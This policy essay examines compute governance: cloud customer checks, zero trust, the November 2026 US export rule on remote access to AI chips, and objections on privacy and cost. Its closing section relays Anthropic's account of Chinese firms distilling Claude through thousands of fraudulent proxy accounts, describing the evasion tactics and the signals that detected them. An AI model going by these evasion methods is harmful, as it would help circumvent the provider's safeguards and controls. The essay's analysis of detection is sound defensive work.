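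*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a system, built on the same power, that could pause dangerous AI development worldwide. Cloud providers would log each use of their machines under a verified identity and refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone they had not verified. Regulators would inspect the logs. According to the paper, this would make access "traceable, auditable, and revocable".

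Remote compute differs from shipping in a way that helps the regulator. A provider can stop the job that caused concern while it is still running, whereas expelling an importer from CTPAT affects only its future shipments.

Cutting off access doesn't undo what the customer has already done. A trained AI model is a set of files, and a customer that has copied them elsewhere can run the model on other machines. The provider therefore needs to notice a problem before training ends. A regulator also needs authority over the provider, or at least its cooperation, because the provider runs the machines and has the power to switch them off.

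### Zero trust

Computer security has a similar case for continuous checks. Organizations used to protect their networks mainly at the edge, so an employee who got past the firewall, or an attacker with the employee's password, could reach many of the systems inside. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a different approach. In a zero-trust system, coming from inside the network does not make a request trusted, and neither does the approval of an earlier request.

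Rose and colleagues illustrate the problem with an airport, where passengers pass through security once and are then trusted throughout the boarding area. They call that area an implicit trust zone. Zero trust makes the zone as small as possible by moving the checkpoint closer to whatever needs protection, as if every boarding gate had its own security check.

Suppose an engineer at the AI company wants to start a job on the rented cluster. Her request goes to a policy enforcement point, which could be a gateway between her laptop and the cluster. The gateway forwards the request to a policy decision point, where a policy engine decides whether to allow it and a policy administrator carries out the decision.

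The engine looks up the engineer's account and permissions. It can also check whether her laptop has the latest security updates, where she is logging in from and whether the request fits her past behavior. The cluster may have its own rules, such as requiring a second proof of identity, and the engine can also consider recent warnings about attacks. If the request passes these checks, the engine approves it and logs the decision. The administrator then creates a credential for this session and configures the gateway to open a connection.

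The checks continue after she connects. If she requests a different resource, exceeds a time limit or does something unusual, the system may require her to prove her identity again. If the engine withdraws its approval, the administrator has the gateway close the connection. An organization can decide how often to repeat the checks, since constant password prompts would make it hard to work. For some requests, Rose and colleagues accept that a check "sometime recently" may be enough.

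These principles were written for an organization's own staff and partners. Under them, an organization can't impose its internal policies on the general public, but it may be able to apply some to registered customers. A company that rents 1,000 GPUs is a registered customer, but the provider doesn't manage its laptops or hire its engineers. The two companies would therefore have to share the work, and the provider would have to trust some of the customer's checks.

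Zero trust also has a more basic limit. It checks whether a person may use a resource, but not whether her purpose is lawful. If the AI company has secretly agreed to train a model for a firm on a US export blacklist, its engineer can log in with her own password, on her own up-to-date laptop, and start a job that she has permission to start. The system will correctly approve every request, and the forbidden work will go ahead. A sudden change in behavior might set off an alarm, but not if the company has done this work since its first day. Zero trust can help catch an outsider who has stolen the engineer's password, but to catch her employer, the provider needs something more like Egan and Heim's checks on ownership and purpose.

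### The provider's interest in not looking

A provider earns money for every hour a customer rents. The imaginary cluster brings in $1.44 million a month, and a provider that asks awkward questions could lose that income to a competitor. The provider has a much stronger interest in whether the customer can pay than in what the customer does.

Banks once had a similar incentive. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, although bank customers also became more evasive. This suggests that companies will look more closely at their customers if the fines for failing to do so are large enough. A $500,000 fine today would equal only about ten days' rent for the imaginary cluster, so fines for compute providers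 would have to be much larger.

Regulators would still have to find out which providers were breaking the rules. Egan and Heim suggest paying rewards to employees who report violations. They also think the government could investigate some customers itself, since so few use computing power on this scale.

The conflict of interest is worse when the provider and the AI developer are the same company or close partners. Heim and colleagues cite Google, which builds data centers for its own AI products, as well as Microsoft's ties to OpenAI and Amazon's to Anthropic. Both sides benefit from fast AI development, so they have a reason to agree on false reports. Heim and colleagues propose outside scrutiny, possible licenses for providers, and rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. They also suggest a registry of chip sales, which would help inspectors check whether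 a provider had declared all its computing power.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a regular outside check. Twice a year, providers would report to BIS or accredited auditors the total number of operations each customer used, with billing and utilization records as evidence. If a provider had 100,000 chips in constant use but reported customers for only 80,000, an auditor with access to the full records could ask who was using the other 20,000.

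This largely answers the objection, because a provider that wanted to hide a customer would have to falsify its billing records. The check would be weaker for a company that uses its own data centers, since it may not bill itself. Like Egan and Heim's scheme, the proposal depends on providers sharing information. Even with perfect records, an auditor would learn how much computing power each named customer had used, but not whether someone else was using it under that name.

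## The case for licensing chips according to who uses them remotely

A Chinese company that wants to use 800 advanced American chips can try to buy them, or it can rent them from a data center in another country. Either way, it could train the same AI model in about the same time. Until November 2026, US export rules clearly restricted the purchase but covered the rental much less. Supporters of a third approach want the government to treat the two alike by continuing to control chips after delivery and checking again who is using them.

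This approach builds on a power that export officials already have. A foreign company may need permission from BIS to send controlled American goods on to another country (a reexport) or to change their user or use within the same country (an in-country transfer). CTPAT gives customs no similar power over goods once the importer has unpacked them.

### When renting was not an export

For years, BIS held that renting out computing power was not an export. It said so in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and again in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's summary. BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as WilmerHale quotes it. The customer sends a job and gets back a result, while the machine stays where it is. BIS took a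 similar view of software on an American server, which foreigners could use over the internet as long as they couldn't download it.

This mattered much more once the United States began restricting chip sales to China in October 2022. A year later, BIS extended the restriction to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The National Law Review (2026) points out that BIS did not expressly say whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented it. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of advanced chips. The article attributes this mainly to data centers that rented to Chinese customers, though it says smugglers probably also moved some of the chips into China.

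Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a May 2025 BIS warning that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trains models for Chinese companies was a red flag. The warning concerned possible work on weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, so a data center operator that trained a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer could reasonably think it did not apply.

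Congress has considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would expand BIS's authority to cover access to American technology through cloud services. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, but WilmerHale reports that it had not become law as of 18 November. Like other unfinished bills, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Three days after the House vote, the Bureau of Industry and Security used its existing authority to issue *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which added the condition that Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips must screen their remote users. The rule also limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of the total shipped to customers in the United States.

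The screening condition doesn't depend on whether remote access is an export, because shipping the chips abroad certainly is one and BIS can attach terms to the license. But it covers only chips sold under those licenses.

### How the November 2026 rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a broader rule on 15 November 2026, which took effect four days later. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It also says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule written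 by anyone else. WilmerHale takes the unusual wording as a sign that officials disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

Its main provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, needs a license if they know the hardware is going to a foreign data center that gives certain companies too much computing power. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so sellers can't avoid liability by ignoring obvious signs.

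"Too much" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,832, and 12 million TPP is equivalent to the 758 H100s mentioned earlier. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive more than twice that amount in a year without a license.

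The threshold is set in TPP, which measures speed, while the one Egan and Heim proposed for cloud customers is based on the total operations a customer performs. A company that rents 700 H100s for three years could do far more training than one that rents 800 for a week, but only the second would exceed the TPP threshold.

An operator also cannot stay under the limit simply by spreading the chips over several buildings. BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a single system, even if they are linked only digitally. If an operator runs 400 H100s in one city and 400 in another as a single pool, and Chinese companies rent them all, BIS will count 800. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers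 from the rest.

The rule covers customers headquartered in Macau or one of the 22 arms-embargoed countries in Group D:5, and customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. A Singapore company whose ultimate parent is in Beijing therefore counts as Chinese, wherever its engineers work. BIS also expects data centers to check for direct and indirect control by people in those countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets this as an expansive definition of the ultimate parent. Such a definition would make it harder for a Chinese company to spin off a subsidiary on paper while continuing to run it.

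The company with the account may also be working for somebody else. According to Holland & Knight, BIS includes access by a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company, helps to train them or supplies the company with models. The National Law Review calls this due diligence "two layers deep", because the chip seller has to know about its customer's customers. If one of those customers is working for somebody else, the seller may have to know about that party too.

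The seller has to obtain information about the data center's KYC checks and be able to show it to BIS. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information to verify compliance, BIS will presume that the seller knows about a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. This gives sellers a reason to insist on the information and honest data centers a reason to collect it before anyone asks.

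All of this resembles an ordinary check before a sale, but the bigger change concerns chips that have already arrived. BIS treats a switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a new in-country transfer, even if nobody moves the chip. The first approval then no longer applies, and whoever holds the chip needs a license, including an operator that had no part in the original sale.

BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule doesn't ban all large rentals to Chinese companies. A data center that was providing such a rental before the rule came out has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a license to continue. Applying by then may not be enough, because the deadline is for obtaining the license. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that the rule leaves open important questions about which existing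 arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

One exception covers commercial recommender systems, such as the software that ranks products in an online store. No license is needed if the data center provides computing power only for such a system and someone files a report with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security.

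The exception doesn't cover a system that generates new content. A Chinese retailer could rent 2,000 H100s to decide which shoes to show its customers, but it would lose the exception if it also used them to write the product descriptions. Since the same chips can do both, the operator has to know what the retailer is running on them as well as who owns the retailer.

### A rental that begins a year after delivery

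In a hypothetical sale, an American company sells servers with 2,000 H100s to a data center in Japan, for delivery on 1 December 2026. The November 2026 rule requires a license based on destination for five countries, and Japan is not one of them, so whether this sale needs a license depends on who will use the chips.

Before shipping, the seller asks the data center how it checks its customers and whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls any of them. The data center shows the seller its records, and all its customers are Japanese companies with Japanese owners. The seller keeps the evidence and ships the chips without a license.

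According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the seller must also warn the data center that renting more than 12 million TPP to covered companies will require a license, and that whoever puts the chips to that use must get it. The seller must also tell the data center to follow BIS's KYC guidance, according to the National Law Review.

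For the next year, the data center rents to its Japanese customers. BIS does not get the twice-yearly customer list that Data Center VEU would have provided. The same rule abolished that program.

In November 2027, a firm in Osaka asks to rent 800 of the H100s from 1 December. The data center checks the firm's ownership and finds that its parent company is in Shenzhen. The rental would come to about 12.67 million TPP, so the data center must get a license from BIS before it gives the firm access. The 90-day period doesn't apply, because it covered only services that existed before the rule. The American seller doesn't need a license for this change, since it no longer controls the chips.

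The data center could instead offer the firm 750 H100s, which come to about 11.87 million TPP. That would be legal without a license only if its other covered customers use very little. If another Chinese-owned customer already rents ten H100s, the total rises to about 12.03 million, which is over the limit. The data center therefore has to keep a running total for all such customers as well as check each new one.

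The data center also has to watch for changes in who owns its existing customers. Suppose a Japanese company has been renting 800 of the chips since delivery, and a Chinese company buys it in June 2027. Even if the same engineers continue the same job under the same contract, on BIS's reading the data center would need a license to continue the rental, because the customer now has a Chinese parent.

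If the data center goes ahead without a license, it breaks the rule. Legal 500 describes a continuing duty to monitor, under which a seller that learns of such a change may have to notify BIS or seek authorization. Any further shipment of advanced chips to the data center would then also need a license. This may be the seller's most useful form of pressure, because a data center that plans to expand will need more chips.

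### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its power over exports of civilian goods with military uses. WilmerHale doubts that the Act authorizes all of the November 2026 rule, because the rule appears to regulate a service that foreign companies provide to other foreign companies. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. That support may make it awkward for BIS to argue that it already had the power.

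BIS can reply that it is still regulating chips. The license requirement applies to whoever exports or transfers the hardware, and export rules have long depended on what the recipient plans to do with the goods. BIS's regulations also define an in-country transfer as a change in the use or user of an item within a foreign country, so a transfer can occur without the item moving. Support for a bill proves little, since an agency may want Congress to confirm a power it thinks it already has.

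This reply works well for new shipments. If a seller knows that the chips will serve a Chinese renter, the shipment is plainly an export, and BIS is deciding whether to allow it. The reply works less well for chips already in a foreign data center, where BIS has to treat a new customer's login as a transfer of the machine. That interpretation is strained, though the existing definition gives it some support.

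The license requirement is hardest to defend for rentals that began before the rule. The data center has not received new chips or put the old ones to a new use, yet it must get a license within 90 days. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition such a license would lift. According to Morrison Foerster, a data center that continues such a rental without a license may "face future export restrictions", which sounds more like a threat to withhold the next shipment than a penalty for breaking an existing rule.

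### Were some rentals already illegal?

BIS has a partial answer for these older rentals, but that answer is itself disputed. In the preamble to the rule, BIS claims that section 744.23, the 2023 control on chips "for an entity" in China, already covered some of them. According to Holland & Knight, BIS considers a chip to have been "for" a Chinese company if the company bought it, directly or indirectly, or was the main remote user, with more than 50 percent of the data center's computing power. Companies that broke this requirement "should submit a voluntary self disclosure".

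The two tests can give opposite results. If a Chinese company rents 600 of the 1,000 H100s in a small data center, it has 60 percent of the computing power, so the older control applies. The new one doesn't, because 600 H100s total less than 12 million TPP. If the company instead rents 800 H100s in a data center that has 10,000, it has only 8 percent of the computing power, and only the new control applies.

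Industry lawyers object that BIS is misstating what its earlier rules covered. The National Law Review calls the reading retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable". Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access through other countries. A data center operator that read the 2009 and 2014 opinions could have concluded in good faith that it was allowed to rent to anyone not otherwise under sanctions.

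Later guidance from BIS did little to correct that impression. *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* describes a notice about chips for companies headquartered in China. In the notice, BIS assured genuine data center operators that the guidance did not require them to stop using chips they already had. But the assurance applied only to operators otherwise following the export rules, so it didn't settle whether the rentals were legal.

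BIS's reading has some merit. The 2009 opinion was about the service of providing computing power, while section 744.23 is about the reason for sending a chip abroad. If a seller shipped 1,000 chips to Malaysia because a Chinese company had agreed to rent them all, one could naturally say the chips were for that company. The argument is weaker if the Chinese company came along only a year later and rented 51 percent of them. BIS also could have mentioned the 50 percent test in 2023, when companies could have planned around it.

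This leaves some data centers with an unpleasant choice, because to continue a large rental after February 2027 they need to apply for a license and describe what they are doing. If a Chinese customer has been using most of their computing power, the application may also be evidence of a past violation.

### Data centers inside the United States

The November 2026 rule covers only foreign data centers, so it treats the same customer differently depending on where the chips are. A provider would need a license to rent 800 H100s in Japan to the Shenzhen company's subsidiary, but the rule would not require one for the same number in Texas. Other laws might still block the Texas rental, for example if the customer were under sanctions.

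If the aim is to deny Chinese companies computing power, this is a large omission. A model trained in Texas is as capable as one trained in Osaka, and the customer can download it from either place. The Remote Access Security Act might have handled this more neatly, since it concerns access to the technology rather than the movement of the chip.

There is a case for treating American data centers differently, because US officials can investigate a provider in Texas, demand its records with a court's approval and order it to stop. They have much less power in Osaka, so it may make sense to apply the stricter requirement there. But this argument assumes that American providers know who their customers are, which the unfinished identification rule would have helped to ensure. It also doesn't explain why the stricter requirement covers American companies' data centers abroad, since US officials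 have considerable power over those.

BIS may still change the rule, as it is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how to add up linked data centers to be among the main subjects. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also reports that the president recently spoke about restricting American companies' data centers abroad, though nobody knows what policy might follow.

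### Who would notice the change?

Customs officers can open a container when it reaches a port, but BIS has no similar checkpoint when a data center takes on a new customer. BIS may learn of the change from the data center's license application, a seller, an informer or its own investigators. If none of them reports it, the data center's chips can pass into a prohibited use without any outward sign.

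The data center is best placed to notice who uses the chips remotely, because it signs the contracts and runs the machines. But like any compute provider, it has an interest in not looking, and here asking could also delay its rental income until a license is granted. The possible loss of future chip supplies is a real deterrent for a growing company, but a weaker one for a company that already has all the chips it wants.

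The seller has less to lose from one lost rental, but it usually can't see the data center's accounts. The presumption of knowledge helps only when the data center refuses to answer or can't answer properly. If the data center confidently gives a false customer list, the seller may have no reason to doubt it. In the example above, the list was accurate on the day of the sale but out of date a year later.

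Nvidia has reportedly set a limit on customers that rent mostly to Chinese firms. This makes sense for a seller, which can judge a data center's general line of business more easily than it can count the chips assigned to each renter. The limit would also fit BIS's 50 percent test. But it would do little about the large data center in the earlier example, which rents only 8 percent of its chips to a Chinese company and still needs a license.

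BIS seems to know that it can't rely entirely on companies. It can individually notify a company that a particular shipment requires a license, and it has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It threatens those countries with import restrictions and tighter limits on chip exports. A government that takes the threat seriously might inspect its own data centers, which would give BIS information that doesn't depend on companies' honesty.

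For now, most of the work falls on sellers and data centers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects them to demand more information about who owns their customers, who those customers serve, and how they all use the computing power. It warns that existing contracts may not give sellers and data centers the right to demand it.

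## The case against routine monitoring of cloud customers

The November 2026 rule gives data centers and chip sellers a legal reason to ask customers who owns them and what they are doing. Many customers and providers would rather avoid such questions. They gave their reasons most fully in 2024, after the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The department received 522 comments, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*.

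The proposal would have required providers to identify every foreign customer, even one renting a single small server, and to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Egan and Heim wanted checks only on customers with enough computing power to train the most advanced models. Many of the critics' objections are strong against a rule for everybody but much weaker against a rule for very large renters.

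### Privacy

US law lets customs officers search a container at the border without a warrant, but they see only goods that the importer was bringing into the country anyway. A provider that monitors a customer can watch confidential work for as long as the rental lasts. Even usage figures may reveal confidential information. If the imaginary AI company's 1,000 GPUs run at full speed for six weeks and then go quiet, the provider can guess that the company has finished training a model. That guess would interest any provider that also builds AI models.

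The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group, supported the proposal's aim but argued that part of it would break the law. Under the Stored Communications Act, a government agency generally needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to make a cloud provider hand over a customer's name, address and payment details. The proposal would have made providers send the same details to the Commerce Department whenever they learned that a foreign customer might be training a covered model. The group also objected that the definition of a covered model was vague enough to include almost any system that generates text or images.

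This legal objection applies to routine disclosure. The group accepted that keeping the records would not violate the Act, and the government could still demand a particular customer's records with a subpoena. A provider could therefore avoid the conflict by keeping records and releasing them only under a legal order. Heim and colleagues expected most record keeping to work that way.

Stored customer records can leak. The proposed rule would have required providers to keep foreign customers' details for two years after an account was closed or last used, which the Center for Democracy & Technology considered out of proportion to the risk. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* warned that such collections would attract hackers and government orders to hand over the data. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*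 (2024), from a trade body whose members include major cloud providers, added that foreign governments might copy the rule and use it against dissidents and journalists.

A journalist who rents a small server to publish anonymously could be in danger if her name leaked. A company that rents 1,000 GPUs has trade secrets to protect, but it has already given the provider its legal name and signed a contract, so its case for anonymity is much weaker.

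Supporters of monitoring reply that providers already collect most of what a regulator would need. Heim and colleagues' findings about billing records support this claim for usage data. Those findings are based partly on interviews, of which there were only six, but a provider could hardly charge for a cluster without such records.

 

The reply about ownership and purpose is closer to assertion. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade body made up mostly of small and medium-sized hosting, cloud and domain-name companies, told the department that providers rarely ask who a customer's beneficial owners are. When a customer buys through a reseller, the provider may not even have the customer's contact details, because resellers guard their customer lists. A joint letter from CCIA (2024) and other industry groups says that providers can't readily access details of how their customers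 train AI. These statements come from companies that would have to do the work, and they include no measurements, but the companies are at least describing their own records.

The trade bodies mostly oppose compulsory identity checks on the government's terms, not all monitoring. CCIA wanted the department to rely mainly on the abuse-deterrence programs that the proposal offered as an exemption, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition praised automated systems that compare an account's usage with its past behavior. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024) also identifies potential in abuse-deterrence programs. Customers worried about surveillance may not find this alternative any more comfortable, since daily monitoring of their behavior could reveal more about them than a single check of their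 registration papers.

### Cost

The Commerce Department estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that its proposal would cost the industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide largely because the department didn't know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or 1,837. The average cost per company is about $11,000 at the low end and $93,000 at the high end. The department assumed that an employee could identify and verify a customer in 20 minutes. It lacked the data to put a dollar value on the benefits.

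The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought these cost estimates were far too low. It cited a 2022 survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each customer review, compared with the department's estimate of about $39. One of its members calculated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up an identification system. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking the American ones too, so the coalition expected the burden to reach nearly everyone and accused the department of requiring, in effect, "a license to use the Internet".

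The member's $1 million figure is one company's estimate, and a bank's review of a corporate client is a poor guide to the cost of checking someone who rents one server. Still, the department's estimate of 20 minutes looks too low for any customer with complicated ownership, because finding the right company registry would take nearly all of that time.

The department considered exempting small providers but decided against it, because attackers could use an unregulated provider to reach the rest of the network. That concern is reasonable for hackers, who may need only a few servers, but it matters less for training large AI models, because a provider with a few dozen GPUs can't supply a large cluster.

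The critics also doubted that the money would buy much security. They cited a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which concluded in 2023 that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers. According to CCIA, hackers could use stolen identities or hide their location, and demand for convincing false identities would grow. But the committee had seen no rigorous studies of the alternatives, so its conclusion was a judgment too. The conclusion also concerned hackers, who can rent a server for an afternoon with a stolen passport and credit card but would have trouble using them to negotiate a contract worth $1.44 million a month.

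Setting high thresholds addresses much of the cost objection. Even a $4,500 review would be less than a third of one percent of the hypothetical company's first monthly bill. Delay could be more expensive. The banks in the survey took 31 to 210 days to complete a review, and leaving 1,000 GPUs idle for 31 days would cost the provider about $1.49 million in rent. A provider could avoid most of this loss by doing the review while it negotiates the contract, or by renting the machines to someone else in the meantime.

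Nobody has published a count of the customers above any proposed threshold, so it is unclear how many a high threshold would spare. Some members of the working group behind Tang and Tran's memo expected a well-chosen threshold to cover mainly large, expensive clusters, since ordinary research and commercial work needs orders of magnitude less computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, which supports the November 2026 rule, reports that BIS expects only about a hundred more license applications a year. Both are expectations, though they fit what is known about the cost of large clusters.

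A regulator that sets the threshold low enough to catch customers who split their work would exempt fewer ordinary users from monitoring. Tang and Tran explain that a provider looking for one project spread over many accounts would have to compare when the accounts are active, how they coordinate jobs and who pays for them. The provider would have to do this for academics and startups as well as for the customer it is looking for.

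Companies may also be stricter than the November 2026 rule, which allows small rentals to Chinese companies without a license. Chip sellers have warned smaller cloud companies that they could lose access to advanced chips if they rent even part of their capacity to Chinese firms, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia Chip Sellers Warn Neoclouds Against Serving Chinese Firms*, relaying a CNBC report based on unnamed sources. If the report is right, a Chinese company that wants 20 GPUs for a legal purpose may struggle to find a provider, because it is easier for sellers to rule out all Chinese customers than to check each data center's running total.

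Universities might face a similar problem under the Remote Access Security Act. *AI Export Controls*, the American Action Forum think tank's critique of an earlier version of the bill, argues that universities would need licenses before their foreign students could use some cloud services. That prediction depends on how BIS would use its new power, since it could exempt academic work or set a threshold that few student projects would reach.

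### Customers who go elsewhere

In their memo, Tang and Tran describe several ways customers might respond to tighter controls on cloud access. If they can still buy somewhat older chips, they may stop renting and buy hardware, which is sometimes cheaper and which no provider can switch off. Those who can't buy legally may turn to smugglers. If countries define remote access differently, customers may move to a foreign provider, or to an American provider's data center in another country. In these cases, the controls would redirect customers without much reducing the computing power they get. Tang and Tran base these scenarios on reasoning and don't estimate how many customers would take each route.

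Customers could easily have moved under the 2024 proposal, which applied to American providers and their foreign resellers. A German company that didn't want to disclose its owners could have rented the same Nvidia chips from a French provider. When foreign rivals can buy American chips, supporters can't dismiss those rivals, as they sometimes do, for lacking comparable chips of their own. The November 2026 rule handles this better because it covers the chips in foreign data centers, whoever owns them.

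In April 2022, India's computer emergency response agency, CERT-In, ordered data centers, cloud companies and virtual private network (VPN) providers to record customers' verified names and addresses and their reasons for renting, and to keep the records for at least five years. ExpressVPN and Surfshark, which hide where customers' internet traffic comes from by routing it through other servers, soon removed their servers from India and served Indian customers from abroad. This shows that providers will sometimes leave a country to avoid identity checks. But VPN companies sell privacy and can move a server cheaply. A company that has filled a building with GPUs would lose much more by leaving.

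The reply about comparable chips is better supported for Chinese customers. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* puts China at least ten years behind the United States in making the best chips and reports that leading Chinese AI developers still depend on Nvidia hardware. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad supply about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and about a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. These numbers are rough, since an earlier version of the estimate, from April 2026, put the overall share at more than a third.

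Some customers have started to move anyway. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips and computing services in 2027. It may now shift up to half of that to Chinese suppliers, according to Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Nvidia, which stands to lose the sales, had warned that the rule would speed up the growth of China's chip industry.

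But Chinese factories can't meet the demand, and the same report forecasts that Tencent's total spending in 2027 will fall below this year's. So far the rule seems to be reducing Chinese companies' computing power as well as redirecting their money. That could change. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, is reportedly training its next flagship model on Huawei chips, and success would weaken the claim that Chinese companies have no good substitute.

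Smuggling is already extensive. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) claims that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about a million chips. A customer who loses access to rented chips could therefore look for smuggled ones, although industry insiders told the Hindustan Times that these fall far short of what Chinese developers need. The figure doesn't show that cloud controls cause smuggling, because many of the chips must have arrived before the November 2026 rule.

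The same insiders say that Chinese AI companies are exploring data centers in the United States and Europe, which they would use through local companies with no obvious ties to China. They consider this risky and doubt they can find large enough clusters. The November 2026 rule doesn't cover the American data centers, and even a provider that checked such a customer carefully might find only a local company with valid documents.

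## Is the approved customer the one using the account?

A customs officer can usually find out which firm has a container at a given moment. A compute provider knows which account is using a machine, but anyone with a valid credential can use that account from any country, and several people can do so at once.

Suppose the imaginary AI company passed every check when it opened its account, but someone else is now benefiting from its 1,000 GPUs. The company may have shared its account with a partner, rented the machines to its own customers, or been working for a hidden owner all along. It may also be honest and not know that a thief has one of its engineers' credentials. In all four cases, the provider's logs could look the same, with a valid credential starting a job on an approved account.

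The provider needs to know which of these has happened before it responds. Closing the account makes sense if the company is a front, but it would punish the victim of a theft.

### A shared account

Say the AI company starts a joint project with a firm in another country. The AI company's administrator creates 20 logins for the firm's engineers in a few minutes, without needing the provider's permission. An identity check at sign-up would have confirmed that the AI company was real and had the owners it claimed, and the company quite possibly meant to use all the GPUs itself at the time.

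Much of this sharing is harmless, as when a company gives logins to its contractors. Sharing becomes a problem when the outsider could not have got approval in its own name. For example, if the outsider has a Chinese parent company and uses 800 H100s in a foreign data center, the data center may need a license even though its customer is not Chinese.

The provider might notice new logins with another company's email addresses, or one engineer's login in use in Toronto and Jakarta within the same hour. Jobs might start when the customer's staff are normally asleep. All of these signs can have innocent explanations, since engineers travel, automated jobs run at night, and many companies route their traffic through servers abroad. The provider should therefore ask the customer about them rather than shut down its access on these signs alone.

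They also depend on the outsider logging in. If the partner emails its data to the AI company, whose own engineers run the job and send back the trained model, every login will be genuine. The provider would have to learn about the arrangement from the contract between the two companies, which it normally has no reason to see.

### Resold access

Resale is a normal part of the cloud business. An open reseller tells the provider that it resells, though it may not say who its customers are. The harder case is an account holder that poses as an ordinary customer and sells access to others.

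The most detailed recent account of this concerns access to an AI model rather than to rented chips. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. The company says they wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the three had to get it some other way.

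According to Anthropic, they bought access from proxy services, which resell AI models through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with traffic from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

Each account averaged only about 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily produce. Checking each account separately at sign-up would have turned up thousands of small customers with nothing obviously in common. A stricter check would have made the network more expensive to build, since its operators would have needed thousands of convincing identities. Anthropic has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which it says the networks exploited most often.

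The useful signals came later, mostly from comparing accounts. In the DeepSeek case, Anthropic saw shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. It also compared network addresses and the technical data attached to each request, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their systems. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and saw nearly half of its traffic move to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. A quick switch like this is a weak signal by itself, because many honest customers also move to a new model on the day it comes out.

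All of this comes from Anthropic, which competes with the three companies it accuses. In the same post, it argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for export controls, which it has long supported. It describes the evidence but does not publish the logs, so outsiders can't check how it matched accounts to companies. The basic claim that resellers run large networks of false accounts is easier to accept than the exact figures.

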